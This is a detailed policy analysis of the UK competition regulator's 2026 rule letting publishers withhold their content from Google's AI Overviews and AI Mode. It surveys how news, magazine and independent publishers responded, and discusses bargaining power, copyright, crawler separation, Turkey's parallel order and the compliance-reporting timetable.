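Google lets owners choose a setting for each folder they register, so a site could test the effect of opting out by excluding only some folders. A recipe site with 20 similar folders could exclude ten at random, leave the other ten in, and after a couple of months compare the change in total clicks from Google between the two groups. Total clicks matter more than clicks on ordinary results, because a gain in ordinary clicks might only replace those the site used to get from the summary. A news site would learn little from simply comparing visits before and after opting out, because its traffic rises and falls with the news, and Google may change its rankings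 or show more summaries in the same month.

If the site has two recipes for the same dish in different folders and excludes only one, Google may use the other in its summary, and the test would then underestimate the effect of opting out. Even a well-run test would show only what happens when this site opts out and its competitors don't, not what would happen if they all did.

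## News trade bodies: bargaining power, payment and consent

News trade bodies mostly welcomed the order, though their public statements were more about payment than about regaining readers. They hoped that being able to withhold work from Google's AI features would let publishers ask for payment to include it.

### What they praised in June

Theo Bamber is chief executive of the News Media Association, which represents UK national, regional and local news publishers. Ponsford (2026), in *Google regulation crackdown in UK over AI use of publisher content*, quotes him calling the rules "a significant step towards levelling the playing field". Bamber said that dominant platforms had until then dictated how they used publishers' content, and he stressed that the rules were legally enforceable. He also looked forward to a digital economy in which premium content is "fairly compensated", but did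 not criticise the order for not requiring Google to pay anyone.

Dawn Alford of the Society of Editors was a little more reserved. She called the order "a welcome step" but said it now had to be fully implemented and enforced (Meadows, 2026, *Society responds to CMA conduct requirement for Google*). She too wanted it to form part of a wider effort to pay properly for creative work.

Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, said that more control and transparency "must be a good thing" and that he looked forward to seeing how the changes worked in practice. He didn't mention payment, but during the consultation the Financial Times was among those that told the CMA page-by-page control would help publishers negotiate terms.

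The Publishers Association, which represents book and journal publishers, welcomed what it saw as a requirement for consent, along with the ban on using search rankings to punish publishers that opt out. The law firm Steptoe, which reported the association's response, pointed out that the rule contains no payment mechanism. The rule is closer to an opt-out than to consent, since Google may use a site's pages until the owner objects.

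Paul Deegan, who runs the trade body News Media Canada, said he would press the Canadian government to require an opt-out. He was the most open about the purpose, saying publishers needed to "create scarcity and friction" to make big technology companies negotiate over compensation.

### How a right to refuse could lead to payment

The CMA made the same argument in milder words, saying in June that the opt-out would put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google. Previously, Google had little reason to pay for articles it could already use for free, and a publisher could stop it only by giving up search traffic as well. The opt-out lets a publisher withhold its articles from AI Overviews alone, so it can offer Google the use of them in exchange for payment.

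How much a publisher can charge depends on what each side loses if they fail to agree. In the earlier example, a site got nine clicks from every 1,000 searches with a summary. If it had left search to escape the summary, it would have lost all nine. With the new switch it loses only one, so a publisher now loses much less by refusing. The most Google would sensibly pay is what it loses when a publisher refuses. That loss is no greater than before, and may be smaller because Google keeps the publisher's pages in its ordinary results.

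Suppose three newspapers report the same court judgment, and AI answers about it are worth £90 to Google as long as it can use at least one of the reports. One paper acting alone can't charge anything, because Google loses nothing if it can still use the other two. Google loses the £90 only if all three withdraw. A paper with an exclusive could ask for up to £90 on its own, at least until a rival rewrote the story.

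The News/Media Alliance, a US trade body representing over 2,200 publishers, warned in its February submission to the CMA that if only a few large publishers opted out, none of them would have much leverage, because Google could rely on smaller publishers that often rewrite the large publishers' journalism. The News Media Association worried that small local publishers might not know the controls existed or have the skills to use them. Both bodies wanted Google to offer and widely promote a simple tool in Search Console, which is where Google put its switch.

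A publisher with valuable material still can't bargain if leaving would do it too much harm. Some respondents to the consultation feared this because AI Overviews are so prominent. The loss in the example is small, but it could grow as AI answers take up more of the page. If 1,000 searches led to 30 clicks on ordinary results and 30 on links in the AI answer, a site with a tenth of each would get six clicks and lose half of them by leaving. The News/Media Alliance had warned in February that Google was increasingly steering people from AI Overviews into AI Mode, where they were presumably less likely to visit the original sources. In May Google announced further changes that build AI more deeply into search.

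Competition law researchers Cohen and Davies went further, arguing in *Opt-Out Remedies Will Not Fix AI Overviews* that regilators have concentrated on how Google obtains content and neglected how it controls the flow of readers. They say the main harm is that Google answers the question on its own page and keeps the visitor, which a publisher can't stop by withdrawing its articles. They conclude that an opt-out fails the basic test of a competition remedy, which is to end the harm that justified it.

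Their point about readers fits the evidence on clicks. The legal test fits this case less well, because the CMA was using a newer power to impose rules in advance, not punishing a breach of competition law. One of its stated aims was to give publishers a meaningful choice, and an opt-out can do that without restoring any traffic. There is some past evidence on the separate question of whether an opt-out also leads to payment.

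### The French precedent

The News Media Association told the CMA that publishers had always been free, in theory, to leave Google Search, but that this had never helped them negotiate fair terms because Google had too much market power. Leaving search would ruin many publishers and leaving AI Overviews probably wouldn't, so the comparison is not exact, and France offers a closer one.

In 2019 the European Union gave press publishers the right to authorise or forbid online services' use of their publications. France was the first country to write this right into national law. According to Eben (2026), in *¿Negociación a través del derecho de la competencia?*, the Spanish translation of a University of Glasgow working paper, Google responded by announcing that it would stop showing previews of European press articles in its French results unless the publisher opted in to having them shown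 without payment.

Publishers therefore had a legal right to refuse, and Google asked for their permission. But a publisher that refused would lose its previews, and Google had estimated earlier that year that losing snippets reduced traffic by 45%. The publishers complained to the French competition authority, which found in April 2020 that Google's refusal to negotiate payment might be an abuse of its dominant position. Eben adds that the authority imposed new sanctions in 2024, after Google had begun using publishers' content in AI without giving them a meaningful way to opt out.

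The CMA's ban on penalising publishers that opt out deals with part of the French problem, because British publishers can refuse and keep their snippets. But French publishers persuaded their competition authority to act on payment only by arguing that Google had to negotiate, and the CMA has not ordered Google to negotiate with anyone. Eben writes that UK news publishers hoped the CMA would follow the French example, but that it has so far been more cautious.

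### When the CMA might turn to payment

The CMA could require fair and reasonable terms under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The News Media Association says Parliament included that power to deal with this imbalance, and in January Owen Meredith, then its chief executive, asked for such terms. InPublishing's *NMA welcomes CMA proposals on Google Search* quotes him as saying that without a "clear duty on Google to negotiate", publishers would still face significant barriers to a fair price. The June order contains no such duty, so by the association's January standard the barriers remain. Perhaps Bamber was polite about the first rule because his members still want the CMA to make a second.

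The CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), a blog post published with the draft rule, that it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on fair terms. The News Media Association called this delay a significant gap and asked the CMA to start consulting on the details at once, even if enforcement came later. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? also wanted faster work on fair terms.

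In its final decision, the CMA maintained that the opt-out would help correct the imbalance in bargaining power. But it acknowledged publishers' concerns, particularly about the changes Google had announced in May, and said that "if needed" it would bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value". Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, was more specific in a letter on 13 July to Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. She wrote that the CMA stood ready to take further measures, "including work on payment for content", if the rule did not secure that exchange.

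The CMA has promised to start work but not to make Google pay, and it has not said what would trigger that work. It plans to watch for deals between Google and publishers as a sign that Google has more reason to pay, but it has set no minimum number of deals or minimum price. Google was already running paid pilots with some publishers, so new deals wouldn't necessarily result from the opt-out.

It is also unclear when the 12 months end. If they run from January 2026, as the News Media Association assumed, they will end eight weeks after most of the duties took effect and before page-level control is due. That would leave publishers hardly any time to refuse, let alone negotiate.

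The CMA's reply doesn't address the association's further complaint that, even if the opt-out leads to payment for AI answers, it does nothing to get publishers paid for the value of news in ordinary search, which they have wanted for much longer.

### What they had asked for in February

The submissions show how much more the trade bodies had wanted than they mentioned in June. The News Media Association and the News/Media Alliance both sent long lists of changes. News Media Europe (2026), a Brussels trade body, sent two pages that made many of the same points but did not ask for payment terms. The three bodies had these requests in common:

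| Request | The CMA's decision in June |
|---|---|
| A control over fine-tuning | Added, through Google-Extended |
| Control by page | Required for grounding in search, but not for Google-Extended |
| A separate choice for each use of content | Refused, apart from grounding in search |
| No use of withheld content found in open datasets | Refused |
| No resale of content to other firms without permission | No general ban, though Google-Extended covers grounding in Vertex AI |
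| Regular independent audits | Refused; Google reports on its own compliance |
| Separate crawlers, either now or if the controls fail | Refused |

The trade bodies' clearest win was on fine-tuning. Besides raising circumvention and bargaining, the News Media Association and the News/Media Alliance had both argued that because Google must credit the sources it uses in its AI answers, it might prefer to fine-tune a model on the material and then answer without a link. That is speculation about Google's motives. The News Media Association also asked about models built solely for Google's search features, because the January draft would have given publishers no control over their training. The final rule closes that gap by covering all training for those features.

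Page-level control mattered to news publishers partly because they often buy photographs and articles from agencies and freelancers under licences that allow only online publication. Both the News Media Association and the News/Media Alliance said that a publisher that let Google use everything on its site for AI might break those contracts. Without page-level control, it might have to withdraw far more content than it wanted to.

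The most ambitious request was for separate crawlers. In January Meredith had urged the CMA to consider a "full physical separation" of the crawlers for search and for individual AI products. By February his association wanted separation only as a threat in case Google failed to comply, as did News Media Europe. The News/Media Alliance still wanted it immediately. It argued that with one crawler for each purpose, a publisher could see in real time why Google was visiting and block unwanted visits, instead of trusting Google to sort the material correctly afterwards.

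Google had estimated the cost at £150 million a year. The News/Media Alliance called this immaterial for a company with revenue of over $400 billion, and it is about 0.05% of that revenue. The Alliance also suggested a cheaper version in which Google would keep one crawler but state the purpose of each visit.

The CMA accepted that separate crawlers could work about as well as the controls. But Google's search crawler would still collect the same pages for ordinary results, so somebody would still have to check that Google didn't pass them to its AI systems. The CMA therefore thought separate crawlers would not be much easier to monitor, and it chose the controls because they were cheaper. Google could afford separate crawlers, but that didn't decide the question because the CMA considered the two remedies equally effective. The trade bodies still lost something, since publishers can monitor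 a crawler themselves but have to rely on Google and the CMA to know whether a control has worked.

Several requests from individual bodies also failed. The News Media Association wanted "prominent" links to sources, placed beside the sentences that draw on them, but Google only has to take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately. The association also asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and for the rule to take effect in three months instead of six. The News/Media Alliance wanted an oversight committee that included publishers. It also wanted a ban on demotion that covered the effect on a publisher's ranking as well as Google's intentions, but the final notes refer to the purpose of a change.

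The News/Media Alliance asked for sites to be opted out by default and compared the control it wanted to a cookie banner. Google's switch instead leaves every site in until its owner opts out.

### Whether Google should have to ask first

Jason Kint runs Digital Content Next, a US trade body for online publishers. He praised the CMA's work in June but objected to its starting point. "But copyright is not an opt-out regime – it's opt-in," he said. Normally, copying a protected work requires the owner's permission unless the law makes an exception. Kint thought publishers shouldn't have to wait weeks or months to exercise rights they already had.

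Others had made the same case during the consultation. According to the CMA's summary, some respondents said publishers had let Google crawl their sites to list and link to their pages, and that AI answers went beyond this permission. DMG Media was among those that wanted Google to get explicit consent. The Music Publishers Association asked the CMA to make sure technical controls did not replace the legal need for a licence.

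A default of "out" would also help publishers bargain. Those that never open Search Console would withhold their work without having to coordinate, and Google would start with much less material. But the default would also exclude many small sites that would gladly take a link in an AI answer and don't know they have to ask for one. In France, Google asked publishers to opt in to previews and offered them nothing in return, so requiring Google to ask doesn't by itself lead to payment.

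Kint also complained that the order does nothing about content that companies have already used to train AI models without permission or compensation. He is right that the order doesn't cover earlier training. Publishers that want compensation for past training will have to seek it through copyright law or a deal.

Courtney Radsch directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies. In *UK Regulator Staunches Google's AI Content Grab*, Radsch (2026) used the phrase "compelled consent" for the old arrangement, in which a publisher had to admit Google's crawler to appear in search and Google then used the same pages for AI. News Media Europe had used the phrase in February. She also wrote of business models built on the "uncompensated extraction of journalistic value". She particularly praised the ban on retaliation, which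 her centre had campaigned for, but found the timetable too slow.

An opt-out that works would greatly reduce compelled consent, because publishers could use it and still appear in search. It would not satisfy Kint, who thinks Google should have to get publishers' permission first.

The British Copyright Council, which represents creators and rights holders, cautiously welcomed the order. Florian Koempel, speaking for the council, called it "tender steps in the right direction", even if "confined to news publishers for now". The council also wrote, mistakenly, that the ruling doesn't apply to film, books, games, design or photography. The CMA counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, so a photographer with a website can use the controls.

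The council would have been more accurate to say that the controls belong to whoever runs the site, who may not own the copyright. A photographer or freelance journalist whose work appears on a newspaper's site can't withdraw it from AI Overviews unless the newspaper agrees.

*A step toward reining in Google*, an article in the Freelance, from the London Freelance Branch of the National Union of Journalists, describes the form of the order's opt-out as a win for Google. It argues that Google need only adjust the specifications for robots.txt, and that the company has long fought to prevent any other means of control. Publishers do use robots.txt to control AI training, through Google-Extended, but the switch for AI Overviews is in Search Console. The broader complaint still applies to both controls, since Google designs them and publishers have to find and use them.

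The article also casts doubt on whether negotiation is getting creators much money. It quotes A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, who said on 1 June that private investors in the United States had put $350 billion into AI in 2025. Judging by reported deals, he thought less than 0.5% of that was going to the people and companies whose work supplies the data. That would be under $1.75 billion. The estimate is rough, and undisclosed deals could raise the figure. Sulzberger also has an interest in the matter, because his company sells this kind of content.

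### The CMA's answer on copyright

The CMA left open whether Google needs permission. It said its rule dealt with problems arising from Google's position in search and was "independent of policy on copyright", which the government was still working on. It added that it would keep the rule under review so that the two didn't produce inconsistent results.

This restraint makes sense because the CMA can impose these rules only on firms it has designated, whereas copyright law applies to every AI developer. The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research group, had warned that Google would need effective consent for grounding while its rivals faced only the general law. Google similarly complained about restrictions that its close AI rivals would escape. A full opt-in rule for Google alone would have widened that difference.

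But bargaining and copyright are hard to separate in practice. If UK law requires a licence for training, a publisher can demand payment whether or not it has used Google's controls, and can sue if Google refuses. If the government creates an exception that lets developers train on published work unless the owner objects, the controls become much more important. The price a publisher can expect depends on which of these applies. CREATe's *New working paper* (2026), the English summary of Eben's research, raises the question of whether competition authorities are working "in the shadow of copyright", reshaping negotiations before anyone knows what rights the parties will have.

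The News Media Association already treated the controls as a fallback. It told the CMA that publishers believed copyright covered the material Google collects, but that Google did not operate in a way that made those protections effective. It wanted separate controls for training and for grounding in the Gemini assistant, partly because it expected Google to resist paying for training, where one payment could set a precedent. It thought publishers might still be able to charge for grounding if they could withhold their content from that use alone. The CMA refused to separate the two, so publishers cannot use that approach.

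The News/Media Alliance disputed that the CMA was staying out of copyright. It argued that the CMA, by letting Google use withheld articles obtained from open-source datasets, was assuming that the datasets' makers had cleared the rights. Free access to a work, it said, doesn't include permission to copy it. The CMA kept the exception for these datasets.

The exception doesn't give Google a copyright licence, and a publisher could still sue over the copying. But the publisher would first have to find its articles in the dataset and then pay for the case. Small publishers hoped a regulator would spare them this kind of burden.

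## Magazine publishers: one switch for every AI feature

Magazine publishers also wanted payment, but in June they complained mainly about the design of the controls. Sajeeda Merali is chief executive of the Professional Publishers Association (PPA), which has more than 200 members, from large consumer magazines to small specialist titles. She was pleased that publishers could refuse fine-tuning, and the PPA also welcomed page-level control. But she called it "disappointing" that publishers couldn't choose by feature or by purpose. They would have to appear in all of Google's AI search features or in none. She said that if they let Google train on their content, there would be "no way of opting out specifically of grounding".

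She is right about features, because Google's switch has a single setting for AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. Her claim about training and grounding is true of the Gemini assistant but not of search.

### Training and grounding

According to the CMA's interpretative notes, Google-Extended controls training, while grounding in search has its own control. A magazine that doesn't mind Google training on its articles can therefore leave Google-Extended unchanged and choose "exclude" in Search Console. A single control covers both training and grounding only outside search.

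Merali was wrong about what Google built, but the mistake is understandable. The CMA wrote in its final decision that it would not require separate controls for each use within search. The binding text requires only that Google's controls cover both training and grounding, and the split between them appears only in the non-binding notes. The binding text therefore gives publishers no explicit right to separate choices.

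Few magazines would want the combination she described anyway. Google can link to a magazine's article when it uses the article to ground an answer, but the magazine gets no link when Google trains a model on it. Most magazines would presumably prefer to refuse training and stay available for grounding. They can do this in search, but they then disappear from grounded answers in the Gemini assistant. The main exception would be a magazine that had sold Google the right to train on its archive and wanted to keep new articles for its own site.

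### What a food magazine can choose

Suppose a magazine publishes recipes, and someone searches for lemon drizzle cake. An AI Overview might describe the cake in a few lines and link to the magazine, with the ordinary results below. AI Mode might give the ingredients, oven temperature and full method, then explain how to replace the eggs. The publisher would like the link in the AI Overview but wouldn't want to supply the full answer in AI Mode.

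| What the magazine wants | Whether it can have it |
|---|---|
| To keep its whole site out of AI answers in search | Yes |
| To keep out only its recipe folder | Yes, if it registers the folder in Search Console |
| To keep out one recipe | Google must allow this by 3 March 2027 |
| To appear in AI Overviews but not AI Mode | No |
| To refuse training but allow grounding in search | Yes |
| To allow training but refuse grounding in search | Yes |
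| To allow training but refuse grounding in the Gemini assistant | No |
| To allow other training but refuse fine-tuning | No |

The magazine can choose which of its pages Google uses, but not which AI feature uses them. It could put a short introduction to each recipe on one page and the method on another, then withhold only the method. Both features could still use the introduction, however, and readers would need an extra click to reach the method.

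Control by folder also depends on how a site organises its addresses. If the magazine keeps its recipes and equipment tests together at the top level, it has no recipe folder to exclude and must wait for page-level control. A tag in the page's code would then be more practical than changing 10,000 recipes by hand, because the magazine could add it once to its recipe template.

### What a second switch would be worth

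During the consultation, the PPA had asked for separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and for training, fine-tuning and grounding. It said grouping the features left publishers with "all or nothing" decisions. DMG Media wanted Google to ask publishers to opt in to each product, partly to prevent Google from bundling future products. Guardian Media Group also wanted separate opt-in controls.

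The CMA separated Google's AI features from ordinary search but left them all under one control. A publisher that thinks AI Overviews are too prominent to leave therefore has to supply content to AI Mode as well. This is a smaller version of the complaint that led to the order.

That tie also weakens a publisher's bargaining position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that links in AI Overviews bring the food magazine 1,000 visits a month and links in AI Mode bring it 100. With one switch, the magazine has to give up all 1,100 visits to keep its recipes out of AI Mode. If each feature had its own switch, it would lose only 100, so it could more easily hold out for a payment for AI Mode.

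A second switch would probably not bring many readers back, though, because Google could easily find another lemon drizzle cake recipe. The equipment tests might be an exception.

The stronger case for separate controls may be about features that don't exist yet. Google says on its help page that it expects to update the list of features the switch covers. A magazine that stays in to keep its links in AI Overviews will therefore also be included in any feature Google adds to the list, unless it notices the change and opts out of everything. A magazine that opts out benefits from the single switch, because it doesn't have to find and refuse each new feature.

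### Google's case

Google told the CMA that search is an integrated product, not a collection of separable features. It said AI Overviews and AI Mode were changing constantly and increasingly worked as one, because people can move between them without losing the context of their question. Google made this second point when arguing against separate data for each feature, but the argument also applies to separate controls.

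Suppose someone reads an AI Overview based on the magazine's cake recipe, then asks a follow-up question in AI Mode. If the magazine had allowed Google to use the recipe only in AI Overviews, Google would have to answer the follow-up without it. The answer might follow a different recipe with different quantities, which would be annoying for someone halfway through baking the cake.

But Google could deal with this by finding a new source and telling the reader, so separate controls would be awkward but not impossible. Google also treats the features as distinct when it suits the company, as in its June blog post, which gave separate user numbers for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Still, a control tied to those two names could become useless if Google merged the features. A control based on what a feature does, such as giving a short summary or holding a conversation, would last longer but be harder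 to define.

Google also objected to page-level control. It cited the burden of re-crawling, warned that people would get a fragmented and inconsistent experience, and doubted that withdrawing single pages would fix systematic errors in its answers.

The point about crawling makes some sense if publishers make their choice with a tag, since Google would learn of a change only when it next fetched the page. But Googlebot returns to pages anyway, and the existing noindex and nosnippet tags work the same way. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association told the CMA that Google could add a similar tag for AI features. Google could also let site owners list pages in Search Console, as it already does for some requests to remove pages from its results.

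Google later accepted that page-level control was feasible, but said it needed nine months. It also said it would be damaging if the industry then settled on a different standard. It still opposed any requirement that the controls be automatable, fast-acting or compatible with other systems.

### Why the CMA required control by page but not by feature

The CMA thought more publishers would use the opt-out if they could apply it to individual pages. Many sites could risk withdrawing some of their content but not all of it. Without page-level control, they would probably withdraw nothing, and Google would have less reason to make sure they benefited from its AI features. The CMA didn't specify a tag or any other method, but said it would discuss the design with Google. If a different industry standard emerges, the CMA will consider whether to change the rule. In June the PPA was still asking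 the CMA how page-level control would work.

The CMA accepted that separate controls by feature and by use within search "could also be effective". But it said they might be more onerous and might make the system so complicated that publishers would find it harder to make meaningful choices. It had seen no evidence that they were necessary to achieve its aim.

The complexity argument is not very convincing for two features. The same decision lets a publisher choose separately for each page of its site, and a second switch is simple by comparison. Google could link the two switches by default, so that site owners who didn't care would see no difference. The argument is stronger when there are more options. Two features and three uses would give six settings for each page, and a small publisher could easily get one wrong.

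The CMA's other reason probably mattered more. It was trying to give publishers *sufficient* control, and a publisher that can withdraw any page from AI answers in search already has a good deal of control. Whether that is sufficient depends on how much the publisher relies on AI Overviews for visits. The lack of a second switch is a modest problem for the site in the earlier example, which lost one click in nine by leaving, but it would be a serious problem for a magazine that got most of its search visits through links in AI Overviews.

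The PPA had also asked for a precise definition of grounding. The CMA's binding text defines seven terms, but not grounding. In a short guide published in August, the CMA explained it as "formulating and fact checking" responses. That explanation is enough for the cake recipe, but less helpful in borderline cases, such as when Google uses an excluded page to interpret a question but not to write the answer.

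Magazine publishers got some further protection from a second rule, on fair ranking, which the CMA imposed on 17 June, according to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*. The PPA's *CMA publishes new guidance on Google search conduct requirements* explains that Google may not push publishers down the ordinary results for opting out of AI training. Google must also give 30 business days' notice of a major ranking change if publishers could act to reduce its impact, and 15 for other significant changes. It has until 17 December 2026 to comply. If a magazine opts out and then loses visits, the notice periods should make it a little easier to tell whether a general ranking change was responsible.

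### Separate crawlers

Many of the same publishers preferred separate crawlers for search and AI, a remedy news trade bodies had also raised. The PPA, the BBC, Guardian Media Group, DMG Media and the European Publishers Council told the CMA that its proposed controls were worse than separate crawlers. So did Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which has a commercial interest because it sells tools for managing crawlers.

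Several supporters said separate crawlers would let publishers see why Google was visiting, and would work better with outside tools and with marketplaces where publishers sell access to their content. A site could, for example, block the AI crawler until Google agreed to pay. Competition law researchers from Exeter, Düsseldorf and Leiden broadly supported the CMA's approach but thought the opt-out might not be workable and raised the possibility of separation, according to the University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google's web search dominance*.

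The CMA judged the two remedies about equally effective and didn't think publishers needed the extra crawling data to make a meaningful choice. Even Cloudflare and the European Publishers Council recognised that well-developed controls could help publishers.

The decision therefore depended on how burdensome separation would be. Google called it an extreme structural remedy, and Microsoft and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress also thought it disproportionate. But the Association of Online Publishers pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers, and DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said a second Google crawler would add little to the load on their servers.

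The CMA didn't accept Google's use of several crawlers as evidence that separation would be cheap. It cited May 2025 figures showing that Googlebot made about 50% of all visits by web crawlers, Google's image crawler 3.3% and its other crawlers 4.3%. A second crawler that covered the whole web would be a much bigger undertaking than any of the smaller ones. The CMA also said that a small extra cost for each site would add up to a large one across Google's index. Many of those sites' owners never asked for a second crawler but would have to serve its visits.

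The CMA relied partly on cost estimates from Google, which had an obvious incentive to make them high. But the CMA used them only as a rough guide, and its basic point doesn't depend on the exact figure, because crawling the web twice costs more than crawling it once.

Separate crawlers wouldn't necessarily have solved the food magazine's problem either. With one crawler for search and one for AI, the magazine would still have to accept both AI Overviews and AI Mode or refuse both. It might also lose a choice it has now, because a single AI crawler could collect pages for training and grounding together. The choices Merali wanted would require a separate crawler for each feature and each use, or further controls on top of the AI crawler. Adding crawlers would cost even more, and with further controls publishers would still have to trust Google.

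### Turkey's interim order

Turkey has since taken a different approach. On 2 November 2026 the Turkish Competition Authority announced that it was investigating whether Google had broken competition law through AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also announced interim measures that its board had adopted on 8 October. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Google'ın yapay zekâ hizmetlerine soruşturma! Rekabet Kurulundan geçici tedbir kararı* (2026), the authority strongly suspected Google of discriminating against and exploiting news publishers.

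*Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) lists three requirements for Google. It must not discriminate among news publishers, and its terms must reflect the economic value of their content. It must also let them decide whether it uses their content for AI, without any effect on their visibility or indexing elsewhere on Google.

The third requirement resembles the CMA's rule, and Google's switch may already meet it, since it had reached all websites by 31 August. The other two go further than the CMA, which has not told Google to offer publishers equal terms or terms that reflect what their work is worth. British trade bodies have been asking for something like terms based on value, although it isn't yet clear how Google would have to calculate that value.

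The Turkish order does not clearly improve on the CMA's rule when it comes to Merali's complaint. Rijo notes that the announcement gives no technical method or deadline, so it leaves open whether a single switch for both features would be enough. The order is also narrower, because it protects news publishers, while the CMA's rule protects anyone with a website, including a magazine that publishes only recipes.

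## Independent publishers and campaigners: delay and enforcement

The Turkish authority used interim measures, which take effect during an investigation. Three British groups had asked the CMA for interim measures in the summer of 2025. When the order came, they complained mostly that it was too slow and that Google might get round it.

### The 2025 complaint

Foxglove, the Independent Publishers Alliance and the Movement for an Open Web filed the complaint together. The Alliance represents small publishers without venture capital or private equity money, and had 45 members according to Digiday's *Generative AI, not ad tech, is the new antitrust battleground for Google*. The Movement for an Open Web campaigns for a more open and competitive internet, and its members include digital advertisers as well as publishers.

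Independent publishers and campaigners wanted the CMA to let publishers refuse AI uses of their work without losing their place in ordinary search, and to make Google pay "fair compensation for all publishers' content" (Tobitt, 2025, *Urgent bid lodged with UK regulator to stop Google AI Overviews*). They also wanted Google to stop using publishers' content in AI Overviews until the CMA had settled the details.

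In their complaint of 30 June 2025, the groups argued that Google was training people to read its summaries first, and that a later ruling might not undo the habit. Google's advertising revenue hadn't changed when it tested removing press titles in Europe, so Foxglove and its partners also argued that the company couldn't now claim a temporary ban would hurt it. But such a limited test is weak evidence of what would happen if every publisher's work were taken out of AI Overviews.

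Independent publishers and campaigners had better evidence that Google could have offered a choice earlier. Tobitt reports that documents from a US antitrust case showed Google had considered letting publishers stay in search while refusing to have their content used to ground AI answers. Google decided that this was a "hard red line" because the area was "evolving into a space for monetisation", so its reluctance was at least partly commercial.

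The CMA confirmed that it had received the complaint but kept to its own timetable. The CMA (2025) had already listed publisher controls among its early priorities on 24 June, so the complaint may have added pressure but did not introduce the subject. The CMA could not impose a rule under the new Act until it designated Google in October, although the complainants pointed out that it had older powers under the Competition Act 1998. The order came 11 months after the complaint, and most of its duties took effect six months later.

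### What Impress and four associations asked for

The Independent Publishers Alliance also signed the *Response to the Competition and Market Authority's (CMA) Consultation* from Impress, a press regulator that oversees 138 publishers. The other signatories were the Independent Media Association, the Association of Online Publishers and the Independent Community News Network, which represents more than 120 local news organisations.

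They called the choice the draft rule offered "illusory", because a publisher that left AI Overviews would lose its place to competitors that stayed. They made 12 recommendations on the publisher and fair ranking rules, starting with faster work on payment. They also wanted the CMA to require Google to design its AI features so that they send readers to publishers' sites, and to let each publisher choose how its work appeared, for example as a paraphrase, a full citation or a prominent link.

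The most demanding request was for Google to remove publishers' past work from its models and have an independent auditor confirm the removal. Google had told the CMA that this was impossible. "We just don't believe this," the signatories wrote, and asked for independent scrutiny of the claim. Google could presumably train new models without the material, but the cost would be enormous.

The CMA adopted none of these proposals, though it said it would bring forward work on payment if needed. It also extended the controls to the training and fine-tuning of Google's search models, which closed a gap the signatories had pointed out.

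### How the three groups reacted in June

Foxglove was the most pleased. Its co-executive director Rosa Curling said in *UK regulator says Google must give journalists opt-out from AI theft* (2026) that she was "delighted", but warned that Google might "wriggle out of its obligations". A week later her colleague Martha Dark called the decision "a momentous step forward". In *The UK Just Said No to Google's AI News Grab. Who's Next?* (2026), Dark urged the European Commission and Brazil's competition authority to follow the CMA. Both had opened investigations after complaints from Foxglove and its partners.

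The Movement for an Open Web was much harsher, calling the decision "not fit for purpose" in a statement quoted by Ponsford. It said the rules were "in principle" a considerable improvement on earlier proposals but feared they would be ineffective in practice. In a joint letter in July, the Independent Publishers Alliance asked the CMA to reconsider.

### Was the start too slow?

The CMA counts Google's six-month and nine-month deadlines from 3 June 2026, so most of the duties took effect on 3 December, and only page-level control can wait until 3 March 2027. The Movement for an Open Web said that the duties would begin in six months and that Google would "then have nine months to implement" them, which would add up to 15 months and end in September 2027.

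Curling correctly gave the period as nine months, but she described it as the time Google had to stop the harm. Google was acting on the switch for some UK sites by 17 June, and the switch had reached every site by 31 August. A publisher that only wanted to leave AI Overviews waited less than three months after the order.

On 4 June, Ponsford (2026) asked Will Hayter, the CMA's executive director for digital markets, why the rules weren't binding at once. In *Press Gazette meets the UK civil servant trying to regulate Google*, Hayter replied that important parts of the control would probably arrive in under six months, and that it was reasonable to give a company time for engineering and testing. The CMA allowed three more months for page-level control because Google said it needed extra engineering work.

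The Financial Times and two news trade bodies had told the CMA that six months was longer than necessary, since Google could build on existing systems. Google introduced the switch quickly, which suggests they were right about that part of the order. An earlier deadline might also have made Google meet its other duties sooner. It added click figures to Search Console on 1 December (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*), two days before the deadline.

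The Movement for an Open Web also said the harm had started over three years earlier. The complaint dates a change in Google's treatment of publishers to 2023, but British publishers had been losing clicks to AI Overviews for less than two years.

### When will anyone know whether it works?

The Movement for an Open Web complained that the CMA hadn't said whether each report would cover a day, a week or a month. The reporting periods are in the CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026), which it issued on the day of the order:

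| Period covered | Report due |
|---|---|
| 3 June to 3 December 2026 | 3 January 2027 |
| 4 December 2026 to 3 June 2027 | 3 July 2027 |
| 4 June 2027 to 3 June 2028 | 3 July 2028 |

The Movement for an Open Web expected that nobody would know whether Google had complied until "late 2027". The CMA should know sooner, because it should have a report on the first six months of operation by 3 July. The January report will be less useful because it covers only one day on which the duties were in force, so it can show what Google built but little about how well it works.

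Late 2027 is a reasonable guess for when Google will publish information for everybody else. The CMA has to review the July report, and it expects to issue a further notice specifying what Google must publish. The reporting notice sets no date for that. The July report will cover only the first three months of page-level control.

The Movement for an Open Web preferred quarterly reports, which Google had to make in an earlier CMA case about Privacy Sandbox, its project to replace tracking cookies in Chrome. Quarterly reports, with the same month to write them, would have given the CMA its first account of the rule in operation by early April 2027, a modest improvement of three months. Hayter also said the reports were "just one element" of the monitoring, since the CMA can demand information from Google at any time and expects to talk to publishers constantly.

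After the first year, the gaps between reports grow to 12 months if the CMA is generally satisfied. A problem that began in June 2027 might not appear in a report until July 2028, so the CMA would need another way to find it sooner.

### Who checks Google's work

The CMA originally proposed that an independent expert prepare the first report, as a baseline for judging later ones. It dropped the idea in June, and Curling said Google would now be able to "mark its own homework". Google writes the reports and appoints a "nominated officer", who gives a view on how far Google has complied and declares that the report is complete and accurate as far as reasonable checks can show.

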